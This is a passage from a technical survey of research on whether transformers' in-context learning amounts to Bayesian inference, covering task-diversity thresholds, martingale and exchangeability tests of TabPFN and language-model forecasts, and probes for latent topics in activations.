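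With up to about 64 tasks in the list, the network performed like the finite-prior predictor, doing well on listed tasks and badly on new ones. As the list grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The finite-prior predictor's did too, since a long enough list looks much like the normal distribution, but the network approached ridge regression much faster and solved new tasks that the finite-prior predictor could not.

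The most striking evidence came from training the network on more sequences from the same tasks, which should make the list of tasks easier to learn. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra training moved the network towards the finite prior. With more than about 33,000, it moved the network towards ridge regression, even though the finite prior would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues call this boundary the task-diversity threshold. At 32,768 tasks, their standard training run contained about 3,900 sequences from each task, so the network had ample opportunity to learn the list.

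A network that remembered the training tasks imprecisely might also do well on new ones. To test whether this explained the transformer's performance, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the finite prior with a narrow normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than predictions from this blurred prior. The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks when the number of weights in each task rose from 8 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. It fell when training penalised large network weights more strongly.

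Aswadi and colleagues found that, in all three families, the recovered posterior moved away from the one for the finite prior and towards the one for the broad prior as the number of tasks grew. For the urns, this shift appeared in the posterior but not in the predictions for the 16-draw prompts. For regression, comparing the priors provided less evidence when the list of tasks was long, because the finite and broad priors are then so similar that the distances to them are hard to tell apart.

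### A departure that may be temporary

The number of tasks at the threshold varies between experiments. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a two-layer network on similar regression tasks. With up to 128 tasks, the network ended close to the finite-prior predictor, and with 362 or more it ended close to ridge regression. With 182 or 256, it ended between the two.

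They also followed the networks during training. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised in the tasks on its list. Researchers call this transient generalization. A network that acts on the finite prior at the end of training may therefore have acted on something close to the broad prior earlier. Aswadi and colleagues saw the same sequence in the posteriors they recovered, with 32 tasks for regression and urns and 8 for Markov chains.

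The explanation that Carroll and colleagues propose comes from the theory of Bayesian inference over a network's own weights. Suppose that one setting of the weights implements ridge regression, which is simple, and another implements the finite-prior predictor, which is more accurate on the training data but more complex. After n training examples, the log-odds in favour of the accurate solution are approximately

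n × (its advantage in loss) − log n × (its extra complexity)

The complexity measure, called the local learning coefficient, is roughly the number of parameters a solution actually uses. Because n grows faster than log n, the simple solution is favoured at first and the accurate one later. If the accurate solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example and its complexity is higher by 20, it becomes favoured after about 20,000 examples. If its loss is lower by only 0.001, the switch takes about 250,000. Longer lists of tasks reduce the difference in loss and increase the difference in complexity, and both changes delay the switch.

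Networks learn by gradient descent, not by this kind of inference, so the formula is only an analogy. To test it, Carroll and colleagues estimated a trained network's complexity by making small random changes to its weights and measuring how much the loss rose. As expected, among networks that ended at the finite-prior solution, complexity rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where transient generalization began. Unexpectedly, complexity stopped increasing beyond 32 tasks, which may mean that these networks had only partly learned their lists.

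Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into a formula for a network's forecasts. They average the forecasts of the finite-prior and broad-prior predictors, and set the log-odds of the finite-prior predictor's weight to

γN^(1 − α) × ΔL − C

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the finite-prior predictor's advantage in training loss, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. To estimate complexity, they run standard compression programs on the code and data that each predictor needs. The finite-prior predictor needs the whole list of tasks, so its penalty grows with the list. The constants α and γ, and an exponent β inside the complexity penalty, are the only quantities they fit to the networks' behaviour.

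The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, both in the settings it was fitted to and in others. For regression, its average R², the share of variation it explained, was 0.97. The average rank correlation for urns was also 0.97, and the average agreement for a classification task was 0.92. The formula also implied that the time taken to switch to the finite prior grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks on the list, which Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed. Wider networks behaved as if complexity were penalised less, and so memorised more.

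Researchers still dispute whether the broad prior can last. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for four times as long and found no change in the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues report that, even with long lists, their networks drifted slowly towards the finite prior, so the threshold may only mark how far a network gets before training stops. The theory that Carroll and colleagues use also implies that networks should always eventually stop behaving like ridge regression, but in their experiments networks above the threshold did not. They suggest that the reason may be limited capacity, insufficient training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but they reached no firm conclusion.

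### "Non-Bayesian" or Bayesian with another prior

Raventós and colleagues call learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the network does not use the distribution of its training tasks as its prior. But ridge regression gives the posterior mean under a normal prior, so a predictor that uses it can still be described as Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions the learning is Bayesian.

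De Finetti's theorem supports describing a network whose forecasts match the broad prior as "Bayesian with another prior" rather than "non-Bayesian". The prior in the theorem comes from the predictor's own joint distribution, regardless of the predictor's history. Laplace's rule, for example, has a uniform prior even if its designer only ever saw two kinds of coin. "Non-Bayesian" is accurate only as shorthand for the network's failure to adopt the training prior, which concerns how it learned, not whether its forecasts are coherent.

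The regression evidence from 2023 does not fully establish the broad prior. Those networks output single numbers, so they do not induce a joint distribution for the theorem to apply to. Their outputs match the posterior means for a normal prior, but this does not show how much uncertainty about the weights to attribute to the predictor. The posteriors that Aswadi and colleagues recovered are better evidence because they come from networks that output whole distributions.

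Networks partway between the two predictors may have no prior. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the weights on the two predictors depend on training but stay fixed as the prompt grows. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior to use would shift weight towards whichever had predicted the prompt better. Suppose we give fixed weights of 1/2 to Laplace's rule and to the predictor whose prior is split equally between biases of 1/4 and 3/4. After one head, the average forecast for heads is 31/48, and after two it is 0.725. HHT then has probability 1/2 × 31/48 × 0.275 = 0.0888, while HTH has 1/2 × 17/48 × 1/2 = 0.0885. The probability depends slightly on the order of the tosses, so no prior over θ gives exactly these forecasts, even though both components are Bayesian. If the formula is correct, a network has an exact prior only when almost all the weight is on one predictor.

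### Checks on TabPFN

TabPFN, the transformer for tabular data, is a Bayes-filtered transformer that people use on real data. Its designers chose the process that generates its artificial training tables, but the posterior implied by this process has no convenient formula. Researchers have therefore tested whether TabPFN's forecasts meet the weaker conditions under which a latent parameter still exists.

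Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, also found that TabPFN lacks the martingale property. They therefore use its forecast only as a starting point and continue the simulation with a different updating rule that has the property by construction. This produces a well-defined martingale posterior, but most of its shape comes from the substitute rule, so little can be inferred from it about what prior, if any, TabPFN's own forecasts imply.

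In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) kept TabPFN as the forecaster throughout and found that its drift exceeds the limits of the almost c.i.d. condition. The resulting posteriors were nevertheless stable, and their intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. For 22 coefficients in a data set on wine, the intervals contained the true value in 81 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 63 to 78 per cent for the wider intervals from a conventional Bayesian analysis. This is good evidence that the method is useful but weaker evidence of a prior, because intervals can be reliable even when the forecasts behind them don't fit any single prior.

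Fortini, Ng and colleagues tested the quasi-martingale condition, which requires the expected absolute drift, summed over all steps, to be finite. Their results for TabPFN were inconclusive because the test needs so much simulation. For example, if a new row typically shifts a forecast by about 1/n after n rows of data, and the drift is only about 1/n², then at n = 1,000 the random shifts are a thousand times as large as the drift. Averaging a million simulated rows would still leave an error about as large as the drift. The test also has to cover many histories and many values of n, and checking finitely many steps cannot prove that the sum over all steps is finite.

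The later version of their work, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026), uses the signed condition, which lets upward and downward drifts cancel. A small transformer trained on coins passed the tests for this condition, but the results for TabPFN were again inconclusive. Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, so the checks so far show that TabPFN is not exactly exchangeable. They do not establish whether its forecasts would converge.

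### Building exchangeability into the network

One response to these failures is to design networks that cannot depend on the order of their data. A transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, ignores order unless something else supplies it. Most transformers supply it with a marker for each position and a causal mask, which stops each position from using later ones.

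Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, compared several ways to make a transformer less sensitive to order: training it on reshuffled data, adding a penalty to the loss, and changing the causal mask. They generated long continuations, as in predictive Monte Carlo, and measured the relative entropy between the recovered posterior and the exact one. Changing the mask worked best, and brought large improvements with 41 times fewer parameters. They point out that the exchangeable units need not be single tokens. In their example of a patient answering a questionnaire, a unit is a question together with its answer, and the words within it keep their order.

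In a later article co-written with Namkoong, *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that recent transformer designs of this kind do not guarantee exchangeability, even though they require considerably more computation. In controlled experiments, these designs sometimes did much worse than a standard causal mask.

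A predictor is exchangeable if its forecast ignores the order of the history and it gives the next two items the same probability in either order. A suitable mask can guarantee the first condition, but the network still has to learn the second, which depends on how the forecast changes after each new item.

A design can also remove too much information. The simplified transformer that Wakayama and Suzuki analyse computes features of each example and averages them, which makes the order of the examples irrelevant. If this design were applied to coin tosses, the average would be the same after one head as after ten heads in a row, so the network would have to give the same forecast. Laplace's rule gives 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten, so this network could not reproduce it, however long it trained.

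## In-context learning in language models

Unlike the small transformers in those experiments, a language model learns from text, which has no known prior. Yet when a prompt lists a few people with their nationalities and ends with a new name, the model usually continues with a nationality, even though its weights don't change. Some researchers explain this as Bayesian inference about a hidden task. Others have tested whether the models' forecasts fit that explanation.

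### A concept shared by the examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) made the explanation precise in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a latent concept θ, such as the usual layout of a short biography (name, then nationality, then occupation). They draw θ from a prior and generate the text with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step as a Markov chain and each state emits tokens with its own probabilities. The concept θ sets the chain's transition probabilities. The training text is therefore a mixture of hidden Markov models, and a network that predicts this text perfectly must infer θ from the beginning of a document to predict the rest.

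A prompt instead consists of n independent examples of k tokens each, followed by an unfinished one, with a separator such as a line break between them. All the examples come from one concept, θ*. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was". But "German" rarely comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi" in a real biography. Such jumps between examples are improbable even under the right concept, and they might mislead a Bayesian predictor about θ.

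The theorem of Xie and colleagues gives a condition under which they do not. Let KLⱼ be the average relative entropy between the forecasts of θ* and those of a rival concept for the jth token of an example. For every rival, the condition requires

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

The terms on the right limit the misleading evidence that can come from the unnatural start of each example and from the separators. Suppose each token contributes 0.5 on the left and the right-hand side is 3. With ten-token examples the left-hand side is 5, so in the long run each example multiplies the odds in favour of θ* by at least e², about 7.4. With five-token examples the left-hand side is only 2.5, which is less than 3, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

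If the condition holds, the model's most probable output becomes the most probable output under θ* as the examples accumulate. The guarantee covers only this output, not the probabilities needed to recover a prior. It also assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly, that θ* is among the training concepts, and that no separator strongly favours one concept over another. When some rivals are too similar to θ* to meet the condition, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

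"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" reports a test of its theory on 1,000 artificial documents, about ten million tokens, generated from five concepts. Small transformers trained on these documents completed prompts more accurately as the examples in the prompts became longer or more numerous. In-context learning failed when the training data came from a single concept, when the transitions in the data were random, and when the prompts came from concepts outside the training set.

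Networks that had learned the documents about equally well could differ in their accuracy on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents, and an LSTM (an older type of network) had a loss of 1.35. After 64 examples, the transformer's accuracy was 81 per cent and the LSTM's was 96 per cent. Sequences that look like prompts are very rare in the training data, so a network's predictions after them barely affect the loss. A network can therefore come close to the theorem's assumption of a perfect fit on ordinary documents and still depart from it on prompts.

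### Exchangeable examples and order-dependent forecasts

Xie and colleagues also tested a small transformer on ten sets of four examples, putting each set in all 24 orders. Its accuracy varied by 10 to 40 per cent between orderings of the same set. The network's forecasts therefore depended on the order of the examples, even though the examples were independent given θ* and so exchangeable.

Part of this variation is presumably error, but even an ideal predictor of the training documents would be sensitive to order, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next through the separator. The predictor therefore does not treat the examples as independent given θ. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that this likelihood is not exchangeable, although the theorem's assumptions make it behave much like an exchangeable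 one.

De Finetti's theorem gives a language model a prior only if the model's own forecasts are exchangeable. Exchangeable examples in the prompt do not guarantee this, though discussions of in-context learning often conflate the two properties. For example, tosses of an ordinary coin are exchangeable, but the doubled version of Laplace's rule gives forecasts that depend on the order of the tosses. Conversely, Laplace's rule remains exchangeable even when it is given a strictly alternating sequence.

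Training on the log loss would connect the claim that the data are exchangeable with the claim that the model's forecasts are exchangeable if the training data consisted of exchangeable sequences. A language model's training data are mostly ordinary text, in which order matters. Fan (2026) explicitly separates the two claims in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, assuming that the examples within a task are exchangeable and treating any effect of their order on a transformer as a deviation from the ideal predictor. Transformers usually mark each token's position, so they would have to learn to ignore the order of examples. On Fan's approach, order effects contradict the claim that the model's forecasts are exchangeable but not the assumption that the data are.

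### Checking forecasts for drift

Falck and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves. Exchangeable forecasts must have the martingale property, so they should not drift on average when a model extends a list with its own samples. The tests covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 in versions with 2.7 and 170 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The models received three kinds of data:

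- Tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- Numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- Patient records that state whether each person has a fever and a certain disease. Half have a fever, and the disease has probability 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without.

Falck and colleagues stated in the prompts that the observations were independent and identically distributed. For coins and numbers, the models received 20, 50 or 100 observations and continued the list for half or twice that length, 200 times in each setting. In the drift tests, they reshuffled the observations before each continuation, so those results average over orderings. They compared three statistics with those from a simulated Bayesian predictor that had the correct kind of model and a broad prior.

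The first statistic subtracts the average of the second half of each continuation from the average of the first half. The second multiplies each sampled item by the difference between the item after it and an item several places later. Both have an expected value of zero under the martingale property. A model that tends to repeat its latest output would fail the second test even if its overall frequency of heads stayed constant. For the third statistic, Falck and colleagues estimate θ from each continuation and measure the spread of the estimates, which should shrink as the model receives more data.

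On coin tosses, most models passed the drift tests when the continuations were short, but GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3 often failed. Failures were more common with long continuations. Given 100 observations from a normal distribution with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on continuations of length 50, although the models often passed at that length when the mean was 0. These numbers are harder to predict than coin tosses because each one takes several tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short continuations of the patient records.

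Longer continuations make the test more sensitive and give drift more time to build up. With 200 continuations of 25 tosses each, generated after 50 tosses of a fair coin, chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.03 between the two halves. With 100 tosses each, it can produce a difference of about 0.014. The short test would therefore often miss a difference of 0.02 that the long test would usually detect, so a pass on short continuations is weak evidence of exchangeability.

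Falck and colleagues measured the spread of the estimates using a fair coin and short continuations, the only setting where all the models they compared roughly passed the drift tests. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian reference. The spread reflects both uncertainty about θ and the randomness of a short continuation. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the frequency of heads in 50 further tosses has a standard deviation of 0.086 under Laplace's rule, but it would be 0.071 even for a predictor certain that θ is 1/2.

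### What a failed test rules out

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but the drift alone does not establish this. The models' failures show that their forecasts are not exchangeable, so no prior over a fixed bias or mean reproduces them exactly. But a predictor whose prior allows for patterns in the order of the tosses can update by Bayes' rule and still drift, as the doubled version of Laplace's rule does. A model with such a prior would fail the test because its forecasts did not reflect the statement that the tosses were independent, not because it updated incorrectly.

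Some of the results are harder to explain by a different prior. In the experiment with mean −1, the numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of 0.71. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only increase the variance of a forecast, so no prior over the mean fits. With coins, GPT-3.5's estimates of θ were spread too narrowly after few observations and too widely after many. As Falck and colleagues argue, a prior strong enough near the true bias to produce the narrow early spread would also have kept the later spread narrow.

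Approximation error could explain milder failures. Falck and colleagues note that if a model deviates from the Bayesian forecast with probability p at each step, it will deviate at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 0.01, this is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. They kept most continuations short for this reason.

How much error is acceptable depends on what one wants to learn from the forecasts. After 50 tosses of a fair coin, the posterior variance of the bias is about 0.005. To recover this variance from the model's samples, one subtracts the square of the forecast for heads from the probability that two future tosses both land heads. When the forecast is near 1/2, an error of 0.005 changes its square by about 0.005, which is as large as the variance itself. A forecast with that error would be accurate enough for most practical purposes but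 useless for measuring how uncertain the model is about the bias.

If drift faded quickly enough, the forecasts would still converge and the model would have a latent parameter in the limit. Falck and colleagues ran one relevant experiment, using 1,000-toss continuations of 100 observed tosses. The two models they tested at that length, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, drifted further than before, steadily towards the outcome written as "1" in the prompt. A finite run cannot establish what happens in the limit, but the drift showed no sign of fading.

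Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, may also matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only tuned models in the study, and they generally did worst. The argument that the log loss leads to Bayes' rule applies to training on text, not to training for high rewards. Fan shows that in a common form of reward training, the ideal model gives each output its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the output's reward, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

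Suppose that such training doubles the odds of heads in every forecast of Laplace's rule. HT then has probability 2/3 × 1/5 = 2/15, but TH has 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the forecasts are no longer exchangeable. If the reward instead doubles the weight of a whole two-toss sequence for each head it contains, HT and TH both have probability 1/7. Reward training can therefore either destroy a prior or change it. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the models may differ in other ways. After Falck and colleagues further trained the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of tosses with random biases, it came closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some tests.

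### Coin tosses with a short memory

A predictor can also pass the drift tests without being exchangeable. The half-step rule, whose forecast moves halfway towards each outcome, has the martingale property exactly, even though its forecasts depend on the order of the tosses. Some language models appear to resemble this rule.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied how open models with up to about 12 billion parameters forecast the next toss of a coin. The models included Gemma-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and OLMoE. They received 100 tosses, the first 50 from a coin with bias 0.75 and the rest from one with bias 0.25. Gupta and colleagues fitted a rule with two running counts, α for heads and β for tails. After each toss, the rule multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ and adds 1 to the count for the observed outcome. It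 gives heads a probability of α/(α + β) on the next toss.

If γ is 1 and both counts start at 1, this is Laplace's rule. A γ below 1 makes older tosses count for less, and in some cases such a rule matched a model's forecasts almost perfectly. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.49 for Gemma-2-2B. As tosses accumulate, their total weight approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is about eight tosses for Llama-3.1-8B and two for Gemma-2-2B. Instruction tuning lowered γ to 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral-7B.

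Starting from counts of 1, a rule with γ = 0.88 forecasts heads with probability 0.22 after ten heads followed by ten tails, and 0.78 after the same tosses in reverse. An exchangeable predictor would give the same forecast both times. Any rule of this form still has the martingale property, because α + β changes in the same way whatever the outcome, which fixes in advance the fraction of the distance that the forecast moves towards the outcome. With γ = 1/2 and both counts starting at 1, the rule is the half-step rule.

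A model that followed such a rule would pass both of Falck and colleagues' drift tests. It would fail their test of spread, because each new toss would still move its forecast by a fraction of about 1 − γ, however many tosses came before. Llama-2-7B showed roughly this combination of results on short continuations of fair-coin tosses. Discounting is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different versions of Llama.

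Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations from Bayesian forecasts to poor priors rather than faulty updating. But if a coin's bias is constant, discounting old tosses is faulty updating, because the order of the tosses is irrelevant under any prior over the bias. Discounting is more defensible in this experiment, where the bias changed halfway and the prompt did not specify a constant bias. Fitting γ to sequences with a constant bias would show whether the models discount old tosses there too.

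When the prompt contained no tosses, all the models favoured heads on average across 50 wordings. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias. The tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when it was 0 or 100 per cent. Adding as few as three tosses to the prompt improved the forecasts considerably. The untuned models thus learned from tosses but responded little to a direct statement of the coin's bias. This is evidence against attributing beliefs about the coin to them, since such beliefs should respond to both kinds of information.

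### Averaging over orderings

Shuffling the examples several times and averaging the forecasts reduces order effects. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) do this in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* to separate uncertainty about θ from the randomness that would remain if θ were known. If a model's forecasts vary between orderings with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 25 random orderings reduces the error from the choice of orderings to about 0.02. Averaging over every ordering would remove this error, but ten examples have 3,628,800 orderings.

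Even averaging a predictor's forecasts over every ordering of its history does not guarantee exchangeability. For the half-step rule, this averaging leaves the forecast for heads at 3/4 after one head and 7/8 after two. After one head and one tail, the two orderings give forecasts of 3/8 and 5/8, which average to 1/2. The averaged predictor therefore gives HHT probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/64, but HTH probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 4/64. It also lacks the original rule's martingale property. After one head its forecast is 24/32, but the expected value of its next forecast is 3/4 × 7/8 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 25/32.

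Jayasekera and colleagues therefore impose another condition. Their method adds extra inputs to the prompt, has the model generate the corresponding outputs, and then asks for the target forecast. This forecast, averaged over the generated outputs, should match the one made without the extra inputs, so they reject extra inputs that change it by more than a set amount. This makes the forecasts more nearly exchangeable for the questions at hand but doesn't ensure exchangeability for every possible sequence.

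Averaging the probabilities of whole sequences over all orderings, rather than averaging single forecasts, guarantees exchangeability over a fixed number of items. For the half-step rule, HHT, HTH and THH have probabilities of 3/64, 3/64 and 5/64, so each would receive 11/192. The averaged distribution may not extend to an exchangeable distribution over longer sequences, so it may not correspond to any prior over θ. If it does, the prior describes the forecasts of the averaging procedure, not the language model's own forecasts, which depend on order as much as before.

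### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for drift in multiple-choice questions, a more ordinary task for a language model than extending a list of coin tosses. They asked a model to answer the same question many times in one list, one letter per line, and they read the exact probability of each option at every line. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

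In Kim and colleagues' example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities of the options drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. They compare the drift to the burn-in of a Markov chain simulation, the early stretch that statisticians discard, and suggest that the model has a coherent belief from the start but cannot express it immediately. They acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, because upward drift after some histories can cancel downward drift after others.

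They also tried starting the list with seed answers, obtained by independently asking the model the question directly several times. This reduced the early drift. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions. The forecasts from repeated answers are average frequencies over many long lists. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better for both calibration error and log loss.

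| Questions | Measure | Direct answer | Repeated, no seeds | Repeated, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| | Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| | Log loss | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| | Log loss | 2.45 | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| TinyMMLU | Accuracy | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |
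| | Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| | Log loss | 5.49 | 1.25 | 1.07 |

Accuracy on CommonsenseQA is 28 percentage points lower for the settled forecast than for the direct answer. One would not expect this drop if the settled forecast were the model's real belief and the direct answer a premature version of it. The comparison with burn-in does not support that interpretation, because a Markov chain simulation has a known target and its limit does not depend on where it starts. Here the limit changes with the seeds, and there is no basis for calling either limit correct.

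The five-seed forecast may be as accurate as the direct forecast simply because its seeds come from the direct prompt. On average, the seeds have the same frequencies as the direct forecast, so a model that only copied those frequencies would reproduce it. Kim and colleagues argue from the law of total expectation that seeding leaves the average limit unchanged. The law would apply if the seeds came from the repeated-answer prompt, but they come from the direct one. The large difference in accuracy shows that the average limit did change.

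The direct forecast usually gives the right option the highest probability but is sometimes nearly certain of a wrong one. Its log loss on CommonsenseQA is 3.04, much worse than the 1.61 that would result from giving each of the five options a probability of 1/5. With five seeds, log loss falls on all three sets of questions, while calibration error falls on TinyMMLU, hardly changes on ARC-Challenge and rises on CommonsenseQA.

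It is also unclear what the latent parameter represents in this task. Suppose someone thinks the answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If every line of the list states the true answer, they should be certain of the later lines after seeing the first, since all the lines will be the same. If every line is a fresh random draw from their opinion, their forecast for A should stay at 0.6. Both sequences are exchangeable and begin with the same forecast, but the martingale posterior is split between "always A" and "always B" in the first case and puts all its weight on a frequency of 0.6 in the second.

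Kim and colleagues instructed the model to draw answers independently, without conditioning on its earlier ones. A model that obeyed perfectly would make the same forecast on every line, so its martingale posterior would have zero width however unsure it was about the question. Stable forecasts might therefore show only that the model follows the instruction. The limit θ is the frequency of each letter in the model's own list, which need not measure its uncertainty about which answer is right.

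Kim and colleagues also trained models to make their early forecasts match their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, and with five seeds it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on CommonsenseQA to 0.07. But a forecast that never changes satisfies the training objective even if it is inaccurate. Kim and colleagues warn that the method stabilises false beliefs as well as true ones.

There is no good reason to treat either forecast as the model's belief in general. The direct forecast better predicts which answer the model will give when asked a question in the normal way. The settled forecast describes the lists the model writes under a special instruction. If both came from a single belief, they should agree on which option is most probable, but without seeds their accuracy differs by enough that they must often disagree.

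### Larger and newer models

Larger models' forecasts are not reliably closer to exchangeability or to Bayesian updating. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the largest was generally worse than the smaller ones at learning a coin's bias from tosses. OLMo-3.1-32B's unseeded answers had the same weakness as the smaller models' answers. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 56.0 per cent without seeds and 75.2 per cent with five.

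*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models received 100 coin tosses one at a time in a conversation and forecast the next toss after each. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But compared with Laplace's rule, the smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 1/2, and the larger models' forecasts often went too far towards 0 or 1.

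A predictor that overshoots could still have a prior. For example, a predictor certain that the bias is either 0.05 or 0.95 would forecast heads with probability close to 0.95 after 75 heads in 100 tosses. Testing this explanation would require comparing forecasts after different orderings of the same tosses. Samanta and colleagues instead varied the presentation, giving the models the same tosses in a single prompt. This visibly changed the smaller models' forecasts and had less effect on the larger models' forecasts. For the smaller models, at least, any prior would have to depend on how the tosses are presented.

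These experiments do not include the strongest models of 2026. The newest models tested are from the OLMo 3 family, and the only leading commercial ones are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the methods need exact token probabilities, which, as Gupta and colleagues note, are unavailable for many closed models. Researchers can estimate a model's forecast by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt, but distinguishing a probability of 0.50 from 0.51 takes about 10,000 samples, and a test of exchangeability needs such estimates for many different histories.

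## Whether networks encode the hidden parameter

Tests of outputs, including predictive Monte Carlo, can't distinguish a network that encodes a distribution over θ from one that reaches the same forecasts another way. To support an internal attribution, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the forecast. In a transformer, each position in the text has a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

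### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as the posterior mean of a coin's bias, as a weighted sum of a network's activations plus a constant. Researchers run the trained network on many sequences and pair the activations from each with the quantity's value. They choose the probe's weights to minimise the squared error, leaving the network unchanged, and usually test the probe on new sequences.

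Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could do the inference itself. Even a linear probe can do some of it. Suppose a network copies ten tosses into ten separate activations, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of the bias is (1 + x₁ + … + x₁₀)/12, which is a linear function of the activations. A linear probe would therefore recover it perfectly, even though the network only stores the tosses and never computes the number of heads.

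Successful decoding therefore shows that the information is present in an easily decoded form, but not that later layers use it. An internal attribution also requires evidence of use, which comes from altering the activations and checking the effect on the forecasts.

### Topics in documents

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) used de Finetti's theorem to predict that a probe would find a document's mix of topics in a language model's activations. Text is not exchangeable, but its topics depend little on word order, so they treated the topic mix as if it were the latent parameter of an exchangeable sequence. The theorem itself is about forecasts and implies nothing about activations.

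They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) as their standard for topics. Like the hierarchical Dirichlet process, LDA treats each document as an exchangeable sequence of words with its own topic proportions θ. In LDA, these proportions come from a Dirichlet prior.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each, generated from five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They then fitted a probe to recover each document's true topic proportions. The probe identified the main topic 82.8 per cent of the time when the prior favoured documents dominated by a few topics, and 70.5 per cent of the time when the prior was uniform. LDA, fitted to the same kind of documents, reached 87.0 and 79.6 per cent, so even the right model could not identify every document's main topic from 100 words.

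A plain table of word vectors, trained together with the probe to predict topics, scored 85.8 and 79.4 per cent, which cast doubt on the transformer's contribution. The words alone are evidently enough to predict the topics, so a probe might succeed with any activations that identify the words. To check this, Zhang and colleagues built five data sets from different sets of topics, trained a transformer on each, and probed every transformer for the topics of all five. Accuracy was high only on the data set the transformer had trained on. If the activations had merely preserved the words, the probes should have done well on the other four too.

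Natural text has no true topic proportions, so the target was the mix that LDA inferred with 20 topics. The best accuracy was 62.9 per cent on informal newsgroup posts and 88.5 per cent on Wikipedia articles. An untrained GPT-2 scored 27.3 and 58.1 per cent, so a large part of the Wikipedia result does not depend on what the network learned.

These probes recovered one topic mix per document. This is an estimate of θ, not a distribution over it, so the probes do not show how much the estimate would change with more words.

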